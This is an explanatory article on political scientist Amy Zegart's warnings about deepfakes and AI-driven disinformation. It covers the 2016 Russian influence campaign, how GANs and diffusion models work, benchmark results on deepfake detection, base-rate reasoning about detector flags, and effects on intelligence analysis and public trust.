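# Amy Zegart on deepfakes, AI-enabled disinformation and the threat to truth

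## Who Amy Zegart is and how the warning about deepfakes arose

Amy Zegart is an American political scientist who studies US intelligence agencies, particularly why they fail and how they cope with new technology. Since 2019 she has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) is bringing a "deception revolution", in which forged video, audio and images make it harder for spy agencies and ordinary citizens to know what is true. The phrase comes from an essay she wrote with Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. Their argument starts with Russia's use of social media before the 2016 presidential election, which did not involve deepfakes.

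Zegart is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and a professor of political science by courtesy. She is also an associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's profile, *Amy Zegart*, lists earlier jobs at UCLA and the consultancy McKinsey. She has worked for both parties, on Bill Clinton's National Security Council staff and as a foreign policy adviser to George W. Bush's 2000 campaign. Her books include *Political Risk* (2018), written with Condoleezza Rice, and *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022). *Spying Blind* (2007), the most relevant to her argument about deepfakes, examines why the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt to terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of what Zegart later wrote about deepfakes follows the same pattern, in which agencies carry on much as before even though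 the threat has changed and people inside them have noticed.

A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds like a real recording. Synthetic media is the wider category of anything AI generates, whether or not it is meant to deceive, so it includes AI-drawn cartoons, which are not deepfakes. Disinformation is false or misleading material that people spread to deceive, with or without AI. An influence operation is a state's organised and often covert effort to shape what people in another country believe or do.

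The intelligence community is the US government's intelligence agencies, of which there were 17 when Zegart took up the subject in 2019 and 18 by the time of a 2021 interview, Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. Open-source intelligence comes from publicly available material such as social media, news and commercial satellite images. In nearly everything she has written on the subject, Zegart uses the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014. Some of the best evidence of the invasion came from time-stamped photographs that Russian soldiers posted online, with Ukrainian road signs in the background. Such evidence is useful only if analysts can trust that the photographs are real.

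### What the agencies caught in 2016 and what they missed

Zegart and Morell's 2019 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, which later gave the book its title, contains the fullest account of the 2016 failure. They write that Russia's campaign aimed to weaken Americans' faith in their democracy, divide them and help one presidential candidate against the other.

The agencies noticed much of this almost immediately, including the cyberattacks on the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign, the passing of stolen material to platforms such as WikiLeaks, and attempts to get into state and local voting systems. Officials warned President Barack Obama well before the election that the country was under attack.

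They missed the social media campaign, which Zegart and Morell consider Russia's most important tool. Many of the Russians who posed as Americans online worked for a "troll farm", an office whose staff post under false identities. The operation may have begun as early as 2012 and was well under way by 2014. American officials already knew that Russia aimed social media propaganda at its own citizens and its neighbours, especially Ukraine, but they took at least two years to realise that it was doing something similar in the United States.

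Public statements by US officials show how little they had grasped of Russia's social media operation. In October 2016, a month before the presidential election, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, and the homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, broke with custom and announced that Russia was interfering, but they did not mention social media. Johnson later said of the online operation that "we were just beginning to see" it. Clapper wrote in a memoir that in the summer of 2015 it would never have occurred to them that Russian operatives might be posing as Americans on social media. In 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the Russian effort was far more extensive than the intelligence agencies had found even in 2017.

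American intelligence agencies did not point their collection systems at social media content inside the United States, and Zegart and Morell grant that they had good reason. Zegart has since explained that watching Americans' accounts raises constitutional questions. But the people running the campaign were Russian nationals on Russian soil, whom American spies may watch. Several Russian intelligence operatives had also travelled to the United States in 2014 to study how to make the campaign more effective. The legal limits therefore explain part of why the agencies missed the campaign, and Zegart and Morell attribute the rest to the agencies' having spent nearly two decades organising themselves around terrorism.

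The campaign reached more than 120 million Americans, though some may have scrolled past the posts without reading or believing them. Zegart and Morell write that whether the Kremlin tipped a close race "will never be known". They complain that the president lost time to understand Moscow's intentions and prepare a response, which holds whatever effect the posts had on the vote.

### From trolls to forgeries

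Zegart moves from 2016 to deepfakes by first conceding that deception long predates AI. In *The battle for American minds*, published in The Atlantic in March 2019, she cites the Greeks at Salamis in the fifth century BC, the Allied plan to mislead Hitler about the Normandy landings, and the forged American documents that the Soviet Union circulated during the Cold War.

Zegart and Morell say AI changes the "precision, reach, and speed" of deception. They do not define these terms, but their examples suggest what they mean. Precision would be the ability to make a particular head of state appear to say chosen words. Reach comes partly from social media, which had already carried much cruder material to a third of the country, and partly from cheap tools that let high-school students make convincing forgeries. Speed matters most when the victim has no time to answer, as with a fake that appears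 days before an election.

Zegart and Morell conclude that intelligence agencies, which took two years to notice people typing under false names, will do worse against forgeries that look and sound real unless they change. They call the 2016 failure a preview of what lies ahead if the intelligence community does not adapt, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will fail.

The 2016 case is good evidence that the agencies adapt slowly, but hardly any evidence about how well they can authenticate a video. The agencies failed in 2016 because they were not looking at the material, not because an analyst mistook a forged recording for a real one, so even a perfect method for spotting forgeries would not have helped. With a deepfake, an analyst may be looking at the file and still be unable to tell whether the event took place. Whether the agencies can authenticate a video depends on the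 technology, and Zegart and Morell argue that point separately, based on the workings of generative adversarial networks (pairs of AI models that train against each other, one making fakes and the other trying to spot them).

### How the emphasis moved, 2019 to 2026

The US government warned about deepfakes before Zegart did. Members of Congress had asked the director of national intelligence to assess the threat, and the director's 2019 worldwide threat assessment said that adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" in influence campaigns, as quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Deepfake Videos Pose a Long-Term Threat to Campaigns*. Dan Coats, Clapper's successor, presented the assessment to Congress in January, and Zegart's March 2019 article builds on it. Zegart notes that it was the first such assessment to list the minds of American citizens as key battlegrounds. She also discusses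 the long history of deception and asks what makes people susceptible to it. She and a colleague had just started a two-year Information Warfare Working Group at Stanford, whose first assignment was to read psychology research.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay followed in the May/June issue. It supplied the phrase "deception revolution", the detailed account of 2016 and the technical reason for thinking deepfakes hard to catch. It also gave hypothetical examples of seemingly real videos, one showing a foreign leader planning a secret nuclear weapons programme and another showing a presidential candidate molesting a child just before an election. A case resembling the second example occurred on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, when a probably AI-generated video linked to Russia falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct, according to the Council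 on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. It is still unclear, as it was in 2016, whether such campaigns change many minds. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) finds that AI can increase their quantity and quality but does not settle how they affect public opinion.

The discussion of deepfakes has drawn much attention, but it takes up only three paragraphs of a long essay. Most of the rest is about how intelligence agencies should organise, hire people, use open sources and repair relations with technology companies. Deepfakes are one of several examples, along with cheap satellites and cyberweapons, of technology that is advancing faster than the agencies can adapt.

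Deepfakes came closest to being Zegart's main subject in September 2019, when she wrote for *The Atlantic* on the anniversary of the 2001 attacks. The article, which Nextgov republished as *In the Deepfake Era, Counterterrorism Is Harder*, compares the moment with the 1990s, when intelligence agencies failed to heed warnings about terrorism. It calls Russia's efforts in 2016 "primitive in comparison with what's next". Alongside hypothetical incidents, Zegart could now cite real ones, such as a fraud in which criminals imitated an executive's voice. She also counted photographs as deepfakes, whereas her essay with Morell had referred to audio and video.

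In the spring, Zegart and Morell had feared that people would believe a forgery because "seeing has always been believing". In the September article, Zegart wrote that soon "even seeing won't be believing". This raises a different danger, that people who have stopped believing videos may dismiss a real one. Zegart says little about the difference there, but it matters a good deal for judging how deepfakes affect public trust.

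After 2019, Zegart puts more emphasis on AI as something intelligence agencies need. Her March 2021 policy brief, *The Moment of Reckoning*, is about how AI could help analysts who are overwhelmed by data. Its main example is a Stanford study in which an algorithm counted the trucks entering North Korea from China in hundreds of satellite images. The algorithm was as accurate as an experienced analyst and 225 times faster. The brief doesn't mention deepfakes, and it mentions deception only once, in a list of things adversaries can do from a distance. The 2019 essay had also called technology a double-edged sword, so this was a shift in emphasis rather than a reversal.

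The book, published on 1 February 2022, began as a plan for a textbook to separate fact from spy fiction. In 2009, at UCLA, Zegart had surveyed students in a course on intelligence and found that those who watched the television thriller *24* were more likely to approve of waterboarding, as Stanford News' *Inside the secret world of U.S. intelligence with Stanford scholar Amy Zegart* (2022) recounts. A month before publication, she explained in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that cyber threats, Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance and other upheavals had changed the thesis. In the finished book, she argues that new technology brings intelligence agencies more threats, more speed, more data, more customers and more competitors. The new customers include voters, who, as the 2016 election showed, need intelligence about foreign interference.

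Sources differ on how much deepfakes mattered to Zegart by this point. The radio station KQED's *How a High-Tech 'Deception Revolution' is Transforming the World of Espionage*, which introduced her book *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, listed them among the biggest challenges facing American spy agencies. It appeared in the week that US officials accused Russia of planning to release a video of a fake Ukrainian attack. The Kremlin denied the accusation, and such a video could have been staged with actors and a camera, without deepfakes. Zegart did not include deepfakes among the five insights she picked out in a digest of the book for general readers. They are also absent from the four challenges that Tyrrell (2025) draws from the book in a review: stronger adversaries, too much data, the erosion of secrecy and poor ties with Silicon Valley.

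Around the time of the book, Zegart also gave a broader account of deception. In a 2022 interview, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Surveilling the Future of American Intelligence*, she said that deception used to be a matter of "elites deceiving elites" about where their troops were and whether they would attack, and that it now aims at mass audiences. This account fits the 2016 case better than deepfakes do. The trolls targeted voters, and spy agencies built to protect a president from being fooled had no obvious role when the target was the public. When the Combating Terrorism Center asked which threats worried her most, Zegart said, "The biggest concern I have is us", meaning polarisation and the loss of trust among Americans. She did not name forgeries or a foreign power.

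For weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Washington published what it knew about Russian troop movements and about staged attacks that Moscow meant to use as a pretext. In *Open Secrets*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay from the end of that year, Zegart argues that this got the truth out before Russian lies took hold and helped the United States to rally its allies. The same intelligence community had faced the same adversary in 2016, but this time the warning to the public came weeks before the event. The case has little direct bearing on deepfakes, because Washington exposed a plan and its spies did not have to judge whether a finished recording was genuine. The essay also argues for a new agency devoted to open-source intelligence. When Foreign Affairs (2023) interviewed Zegart about the essay, the topics included the growing danger of gathering intelligence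 from human sources and what the war in Ukraine had revealed about spying.

Zegart's more recent work has moved further from deepfakes, to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the competition for scientific talent and the use of AI in war. A second book on political risk with Condoleezza Rice is nearly finished. When Colin Kahl, the director of the Freeman Spogli Institute, interviewed Zegart in October 2026, the topics included drones, the growing power of private technology companies and the need for independent tests of the most advanced AI models, according to the summary in Morgan's *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (2026). The summary also lists a technological "Pearl Harbor", a blow from a rival such as China that the agencies fail to see coming, but it does not list deepfakes.

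## How deepfakes are made and whether they can be detected

In an essay on the Hoover Institution's website, Zegart and Morell write that teams at Stanford and the University of Washington had produced videos of Barack Obama saying things he never said, and that simplified code was spreading, even to high-school students. They argue that because the two algorithms in a generative adversarial network learn by competing, any detectors are "unlikely to work for long before being outsmarted".

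The claim about access has held up well. For a set of test videos called *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, each from a written description or a single starting frame. They used four commercial generators through one paid website and ran three open-source generators themselves. The open-source generators took between 3 and 33 minutes per clip on one data-centre chip. The website's terms ruled out official statements at a podium, so they made those clips with the open-source generators alone.

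### How a generative adversarial network works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It uses two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from a collection of real examples. Training repeats a short cycle:

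1. The generator makes a batch of fake images.
2. The discriminator scores the fakes and an equal number of real images.
3. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that real images score closer to 1 and fakes closer to 0.
4. The generator makes a fresh batch, the discriminator scores it, and the program adjusts the generator in whatever direction would have raised those scores.

Both adjustments act on the same quantity:

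V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is the fake that the generator makes from z, D is the discriminator's score and E means an average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. For a given generator, the score that maximizes V is p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data is how likely the image is among real pictures and p_g is how likely it is among the generator's. An image three times as likely among real pictures as among the generator's should score 0.75. If the generator comes to match the real pictures exactly, the best score is 0.5 for every image, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

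Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training ends with generated images statistically indistinguishable from real ones if the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its best in every round. No detector could then identify a fake from the image alone, which is the strongest support for Zegart and Morell's conclusion, though they don't mention it. Real networks do not meet those conditions, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge in their 2014 paper that such networks lack theoretical guarantees.

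Zegart and Morell attribute the technique to "a Google engineer in 2014". The year is right, but the paper that introduced it lists all eight authors at the Université de Montréal. The mistake, which may have arisen because Goodfellow later worked at Google, doesn't affect their argument.

### The discriminator is not the detector

A bigger problem is that an agency would check a video with different software from the discriminator. The discriminator learns from the output of one generator, and developers normally set it aside when training ends. An outside detector can have a different design and learn from hundreds of generators, and the generator has not been trained to fool it. A fake that scores 0.5 with its own discriminator may still contain traces that other software can easily detect.

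There is some evidence that this happens. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026), who work for the detection company BitMind, tested their detector on images from 21 generators. Only two were generative adversarial networks, and the detector identified the output of both almost perfectly. Miyachi and Uys attribute this to well-known marks that such networks leave when they enlarge an image. They were testing their own product, but the result counts against the claim that adversarial training makes fakes "uniquely hard to detect".

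Most current image and video generators are diffusion models, which work differently. A developer adds random noise to real pictures in known amounts and trains a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time, usually guided by a written description, until an image appears. Diffusion needs no discriminator, although some developers add one to sharpen the results or speed up the process. So most forgeries no longer come from the mechanism that Zegart and Morell described in 2019, and if detectors still fail, it must be for another reason.

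### What tests on recent fakes found

Detectors still fail. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected material that people had suspected was fake. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the public, could submit suspect files. The rest came from social media posts that users had flagged. The collection has 2,036 videos, 964 of them fake, along with 1,975 images and 56.5 hours of audio. Seven people labelled the files by tracing originals, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation, and dropped any they could not classify.

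A common measure for detectors is the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The best open-source video detector scored 0.96 on the older collections its developers used, but 0.63 on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Two others scored 0.50 and 0.51. The best commercial video detector was right 78% of the time. No commercial product reached 90% accuracy for video, images or audio. Chandra and colleagues expect roughly that accuracy from human forensic analysts. The best audio result, 89%, probably overstates the detector's accuracy, because the labellers had relied partly on commercial audio detectors to decide which recordings were fake.

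People tended to submit files they could not judge by eye, so the test is probably harder than detecting fakes in an ordinary social media feed. That makes it a reasonable guide for an intelligence agency, which would also worry most about hard cases.

The errors suggest that the detectors failed because they had been trained on older kinds of fakes, not because anyone had designed the new ones to evade them. Two of the open-source video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models. When Chandra and colleagues trained them further on part of the new collection, the gap shrank to 5.4%. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a similar case, a detector that scores around 99% on controlled collections and about 80% on fakes gathered from the internet.

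Shykula and colleagues found the same weakness with newer generators. They tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, and their AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. A score below 0.5 means a detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real videos. One detector did this in about 86% of comparisons between real videos and clips from the generator Grok Imagine.

People also did badly at telling DF26 fakes from real videos. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. They spotted only 25% of the fakes from one generator, about the same rate at which they mistook real videos for fakes. Three of the detectors did fairly well on the same clips, with AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84, so software can find traces that people miss.

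After Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one open-source generator, its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo 3.1 but fell slightly on Kling 3.0, another commercial generator. Retraining on clips from a different open-source generator lowered its average AUC. Newer training data can improve detection, but it is hard to know in advance which data will help.

### When the forger can test against the detector

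Zegart and Morell's conclusion is better supported when a forger has access to the detector. A forger who can submit files and see the scores can alter a fake, check whether it now looks less suspicious, and keep the changes that work. The outside detector then takes the discriminator's place, and the contest Zegart and Morell described actually occurs.

Keeping a detector secret would help, but perhaps not enough. Miyachi and Uys tested their detector on images with small alterations that other researchers had designed to fool seven different detectors. Its AUC fell from 0.969 on the unaltered set to 0.821 with moderate alterations and 0.695 with the strongest. *VendorBench-100* (2026) also cites studies in which deliberate alterations defeated detectors that otherwise performed well.

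Competition can improve detectors as well as fakes, a point Zegart and Morell leave out. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, and expected both to improve. BitMind runs a contest on this principle, rewarding some participants for making fakes that current detectors miss and others for submitting better detectors. On a fixed set of videos from recent generators, its November 2025 detector had an AUC of 0.864 and its April 2026 detector had an AUC of 0.936. The later version had trained on other output from those generators, so the gain shows that updating a detector helps but is weak evidence of how well it would detect fakes from a generator absent from its training data.

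"Unlikely to work for long" therefore fairly describes a detector that nobody updates. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that fakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created to catch them.

### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when few of the videos it checks are fake. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, 77% of the videos flagged by the best commercial video detector were fake, but so were nearly half of all the videos in the test. An agency watching a large stream of footage would probably see a much smaller share of fakes.

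Suppose, using invented numbers, an agency screens 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos. It therefore flags 95 fakes and 495 real videos, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are correct.

The agency could not treat such a flag as proof that a video is fake. If it threw out every flagged video, it would lose 495 pieces of genuine evidence to remove 95 forgeries. The detector would still help analysts decide what to examine first, since it narrows 10,000 videos to 590 and misses only five fakes. Those five could be the most important, though, because a hostile state would put its best work into the fakes that mattered most.

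Measured error rates give a worse result. At its default setting, BitMind's detector caught 58% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. At those rates, it would flag about 1,400 of the same 10,000 videos, and only 4% of those flagged would be fake. At a stricter setting that wrongly flags only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. About a fifth of the videos it flagged would then be fake, but it would miss 76 of the 100 fakes.

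How often a detector's flags are right depends on how common fakes are. Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If half of the 10,000 videos were fake, the detector in the illustration would raise 5,000 flags and 95% would be right. Farid's "fake" may cover much more than deepfakes, and an agency mainly collects material other than popular posts. But an agency cannot tell how likely a flagged video is to be fake without some idea of the share of fakes in its own material.

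### From the Pelosi video to the Rubio impersonation

In the September 2019 article that Nextgov republished, Zegart cites three real incidents to show that deepfakes were becoming "difficult to authenticate, widely available, and easy to use". The incidents support that claim to very different degrees.

The altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, was almost certainly not a deepfake. Zegart calls it "doctored", but lists it directly after crediting advances in AI. Someone had slowed real footage to about 75% of its original speed and apparently changed the pitch so that the voice still sounded natural, according to The Independent's *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*. Specialists consulted for Valverde's *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech* (2019) found stretched audio and duplicate frames, and none mentioned AI. "Anybody can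 do this," Farid told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Washington Times (2019). The video had at least 2.4 million views within two days of the speech. It is good evidence that a crude edit can spread widely, but it is not evidence of how hard deepfakes are to detect.

The Mark Zuckerberg video did use AI. By Zegart's account, two artists and a small technology company made it after Facebook refused to remove the Pelosi clip, and posted it on Instagram. In the video, a fake Zuckerberg appeared on what looked like a CBS News programme and boasted of controlling billions of people's stolen data. The video shows that a small group could make a fake of this kind in 2019, but Zegart does not report that it fooled anyone.

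The voice fraud is the strongest of the three examples. Zegart, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes an executive at a British-based energy firm who took a call from someone he believed to be his boss. The voice was an AI imitation, complete with his boss's slight German accent, and the call led to a transfer of $243,000. The executive was deceived even though he knew the real voice, and he had little chance to check it with a detector during a live call.

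Six years later, in mid-June 2025, someone tried something similar by creating an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor used it to send texts and voice messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) cites an official who called the attempts "not very sophisticated" and said they had failed. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Deepfakes and the War on Trust* claims that they drew a few responses, but gives no source.

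According to The Cipher Brief, a convincing voice clone now needs as little as 15 seconds of audio, and the tools for faking video are free or cheap. Zegart doesn't say how much the 2019 fraud cost to carry out, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

The change in targets is clearer. The energy firm lost money, whereas the State Department worried about information that officials might pass to an impostor. Lee also reports that the FBI had warned that spring of a campaign using AI-generated voices of senior officials, and that people had received calls from a voice resembling that of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. In 2022 Zegart described deception as having moved from elites to mass audiences, but these impostors targeted a few powerful people in private.

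## What forgeries do to intelligence analysis and public trust

Whoever posed as Marco Rubio wrote directly to the officials they hoped to fool, but a forgery meant to mislead the US government about another country would usually have to get past intelligence analysts first. In their essay on the Hoover Institution website, Zegart and Morell give the example of a seemingly real video of a foreign leader discussing plans for a secret nuclear weapons programme. They do not describe how an agency would handle the video. In simplified form, the agency would collect it, check its source, look for corroboration, and write an assessment for policymakers.

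### A forged video inside an agency

Suppose the video appears on social media and an agency's software collects it. Easily made forgeries complicate collection mainly by adding to the material analysts must sort. If the agency uses AI to sort it, an adversary can try to mislead the software. Probasco (2026) argues in *The Data Is the Target* that relying on AI analysis makes it possible to corrupt data as a military strategy. Analysts still need not believe a video just because the agency has collected it.

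The analyst then asks who posted the video, how they got it and whether an earlier version exists. Looking for an earlier version used to expose many fakes. A reverse image search could show within minutes that supposedly new footage was old, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, but a wholly synthetic video has no original to find. A fake can also appear on a familiar channel. In December 2023 an Iranian group called Cotton Sandstorm hijacked streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada and broadcast a newscast with an AI-generated presenter. The analyst could also run a detector, but given the error rates, the result would be only one piece of evidence.

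If a human source hands over the video, the agency can examine that person's record and access. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, warns that AI weakens this check too. Thomas Mulligan is a RAND Corporation researcher and a former CIA case officer, someone who recruits and handles foreign agents. His article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* gives his own views, not the government's. He writes that a dishonest agent could have a language model write plausible false intelligence by giving it colleagues' names, an organisation's structure and his own past reports. Faking video to support the story used to require an intelligence service's help, but now the agent can do it alone. The agency can still investigate whether he works where he claims and meets the people he says he meets.

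Corroboration is probably the analyst's best protection. A nuclear weapons programme needs buildings, equipment and specialists, so a real one should leave traces outside the video. Zegart and Morell give an example from 2014, when social media posts showed a Russian SA-11 air defence system moving into eastern Ukraine shortly before Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down, and later returning to Russia. Faking this would require a series of images that agreed with one another and with the terrain.

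Forgers can also fake some of the supporting evidence. Iran's disinformation campaign in 2026 included AI-manipulated satellite images of US installations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The United States can check such images against pictures from its own satellites, but most journalists and smaller governments cannot. A lack of corroboration doesn't prove that the video is fake either, because a well-hidden programme may leave few traces.

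### How cheap forgery weakens genuine evidence

When analysts write an assessment, they have to decide how much the video should change their minds. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, describes the heart of their work as forming hypotheses, judging between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. A standard rule of probability shows how forgery affects the result:

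odds after seeing the video = odds before × P(video | programme) / P(video | no programme)

The fraction compares how likely such a video is to appear if the programme exists with how likely it is if the programme does not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts start with a 10% chance that the programme exists. If it does, there is a 2% chance that a genuine video of it will leak. When forging is hard, there is a 0.1% chance that someone will fake a video, whether or not the programme exists. The video is 21 times as likely to appear if there is a programme (2.1% against 0.1%), so the analysts should raise their estimate from 10% to 70%. If cheap tools raise the chance of a fake to 1%, the video is only three times as likely to appear if there is a programme (3% against 1%), and the estimate should rise only to 25%.

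The analysts would make the same calculation if the video were genuine, because they cannot tell whether it is. When forgeries are easy to make, real recordings become less useful to analysts, even those who never fall for a fake. Independent evidence can restore much of that value. A separate report that was ten times as likely to appear if the programme existed as if it did not would raise the 25% probability to about 77%.

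Analysts can also go wrong by clinging to what they already believe. If they expect a country to seek nuclear weapons, they may not scrutinise a forged video closely enough when it seems to confirm this. Zegart recommends "red cells", teams whose job is to challenge the prevailing view, such as the one the CIA set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, she praised the analysts who found Osama bin Laden for discarding their assumptions that he was in the mountains, heavily guarded and away from his family. Forgery makes it more valuable to question assumptions, but analysts needed to do so long before deepfakes. Zegart and Morell count the assessments of Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes before the Iraq war among intelligence's disastrous errors.

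### Credibility, timeliness and the difficulty of backing down

Credibility is one of two pressures that Zegart and Morell say analysts face when they use open sources. Bloggers, citizen reporters and others who post online have an incentive to be quick and provocative, while an analyst has to be right. In her digest of the book, Zegart adds that open-source work has no mandatory training or quality control, and that nobody gets fired for a mistake.

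Outsiders can correct errors as well as spread them. Zegart describes a loose community of hobbyists, activists, physicists and others who have identified parts of the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and discovered hundreds of new Chinese missile silos. These people would surely examine a video about a secret nuclear programme. She also credits Bellingcat, which investigates using public material, with controlling quality while relying on volunteers. People would probably share a forged video carelessly before experts scrutinised it.

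The second pressure is timeliness. Policymakers can see raw material on their phones before an analyst has vetted it, and may form a judgment without waiting for the assessment. To stay relevant, analysts have to work faster, sometimes at the expense of depth. Zegart and Morell report that consoles in US Strategic Command's underground nuclear command centre display Twitter beside classified feeds. They contrast this with 1962, when photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President John F. Kennedy both evidence of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and time to deal with them.

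The forged nuclear video could therefore do the most harm at the delivery stage. An agency may do everything right and still deliver its assessment after the president has condemned the foreign leader on television. The analysts' main protection is their reputation, because a president who trusts them may wait for their assessment. Zegart and Morell call the agencies' commitment to objectivity their most valuable asset. In 2019 they worried that the president was straining that commitment by publicly disparaging the agencies.

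A public video also makes it harder for leaders to back down, because each side comes under pressure to act. Zegart's example is the Soviet war in Afghanistan, when the United States secretly armed the rebels. The Soviets knew, but both governments pretended otherwise, which she says helped keep the Cold War from escalating. Open-source investigators who expose such pretenses in real time could make a crisis more dangerous. Her example concerns true information, but a forgery would add the risk that the public demands action over something that never happened, while the accused leader's honest denial sounds like a lie.

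In spring 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). An unnamed source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". The case involved no forgery, so it reveals little about deepfakes, but it suggests that a serious error can get past military checks and into operational planning.

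### Why meeting a source in person may matter more

Mulligan argues that forgeries make human spies more valuable. He imagines a hostile country that uses AI to add ten fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting. Only one call in 11 would then be real, and an agency unable to tell them apart might be better off not listening. A human agent may know that a particular call took place, and can then confirm that the intercept is real even without knowing what was said.

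He concludes that people should trust digital messages less by default. A friend's request for money is probably genuine if made in person, but the same request by phone or video may well be a scam. For spies, he favours old methods such as the dead drop, in which an agent leaves material at an agreed place for a case officer to collect. Done properly, this gives the officer confidence about who sent the information, though the agent may still be lying or mistaken.

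The argument is plausible, but Mulligan presents it as advice to agencies and makes few claims about current operations. He also says AI creates a serious obstacle by letting hostile security services search camera footage for suspicious meetings and follow case officers with cheap drones. The danger of meeting face to face may therefore grow while such contact becomes more trustworthy, particularly in a country with something like a nuclear programme to hide.

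In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' trust in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He said this would affect operations and the country's ability to unite against an attack. His evidence included deepfakes his own staff had made as pranks, which he thought an outsider probably could not have spotted. An unnamed military counter-intelligence official predicted that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect."

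Neither gave an example of an operation that failed because of a deepfake. Bradley also said that faster, AI-enabled intelligence had made possible missions that special operators could not have attempted a few years earlier. A former State Department official had a more specific complaint, saying that the government had dismantled offices that tracked foreign influence, including the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The official added that analysts elsewhere could see that raising the subject would not help their careers. A forgery may then go unchallenged, much as in 2016, because nobody has the job of looking for it.

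### Citizens' minds as a target

Members of the public have no analysts or red cells. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* describes people's own ability to recognise AI-generated content as the main defence against it, but the volunteers who tested the DF26 clips caught only about half the fakes.

Zegart's case for worrying about citizens rests partly on psychology. In the article from The Atlantic, she writes that the research her Stanford working group read "drove home how vulnerable we all are to wishful thinking and manipulation." Her digest of the book describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told participants about a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active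 in the feminist movement. Between 85% and 90% of participants chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The experiment suggests why a detailed lie can be persuasive. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be entirely true but can make it more believable. A video supplies a face, a voice and a setting, so the viewer doesn't have to imagine them.

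But the Linda experiment tested how people judge probabilities, not whether a foreign government can change their political beliefs. People who reason badly may still be hard to steer toward a particular view, especially on subjects about which they have firm opinions. Bias can make people reject the truth as well as accept a lie. In Zegart's own example from war, Douglas MacArthur was so sure in 1950 that China would stay out of the Korean War that he discounted the intelligence suggesting otherwise. New Humanist's *The future of spycraft* links the same kind of mental shortcut to Volodymyr Zelensky's failure to foresee Russia's 2022 invasion.

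### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake and hope to be believed. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They noted that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so warnings like Zegart's can add to it.

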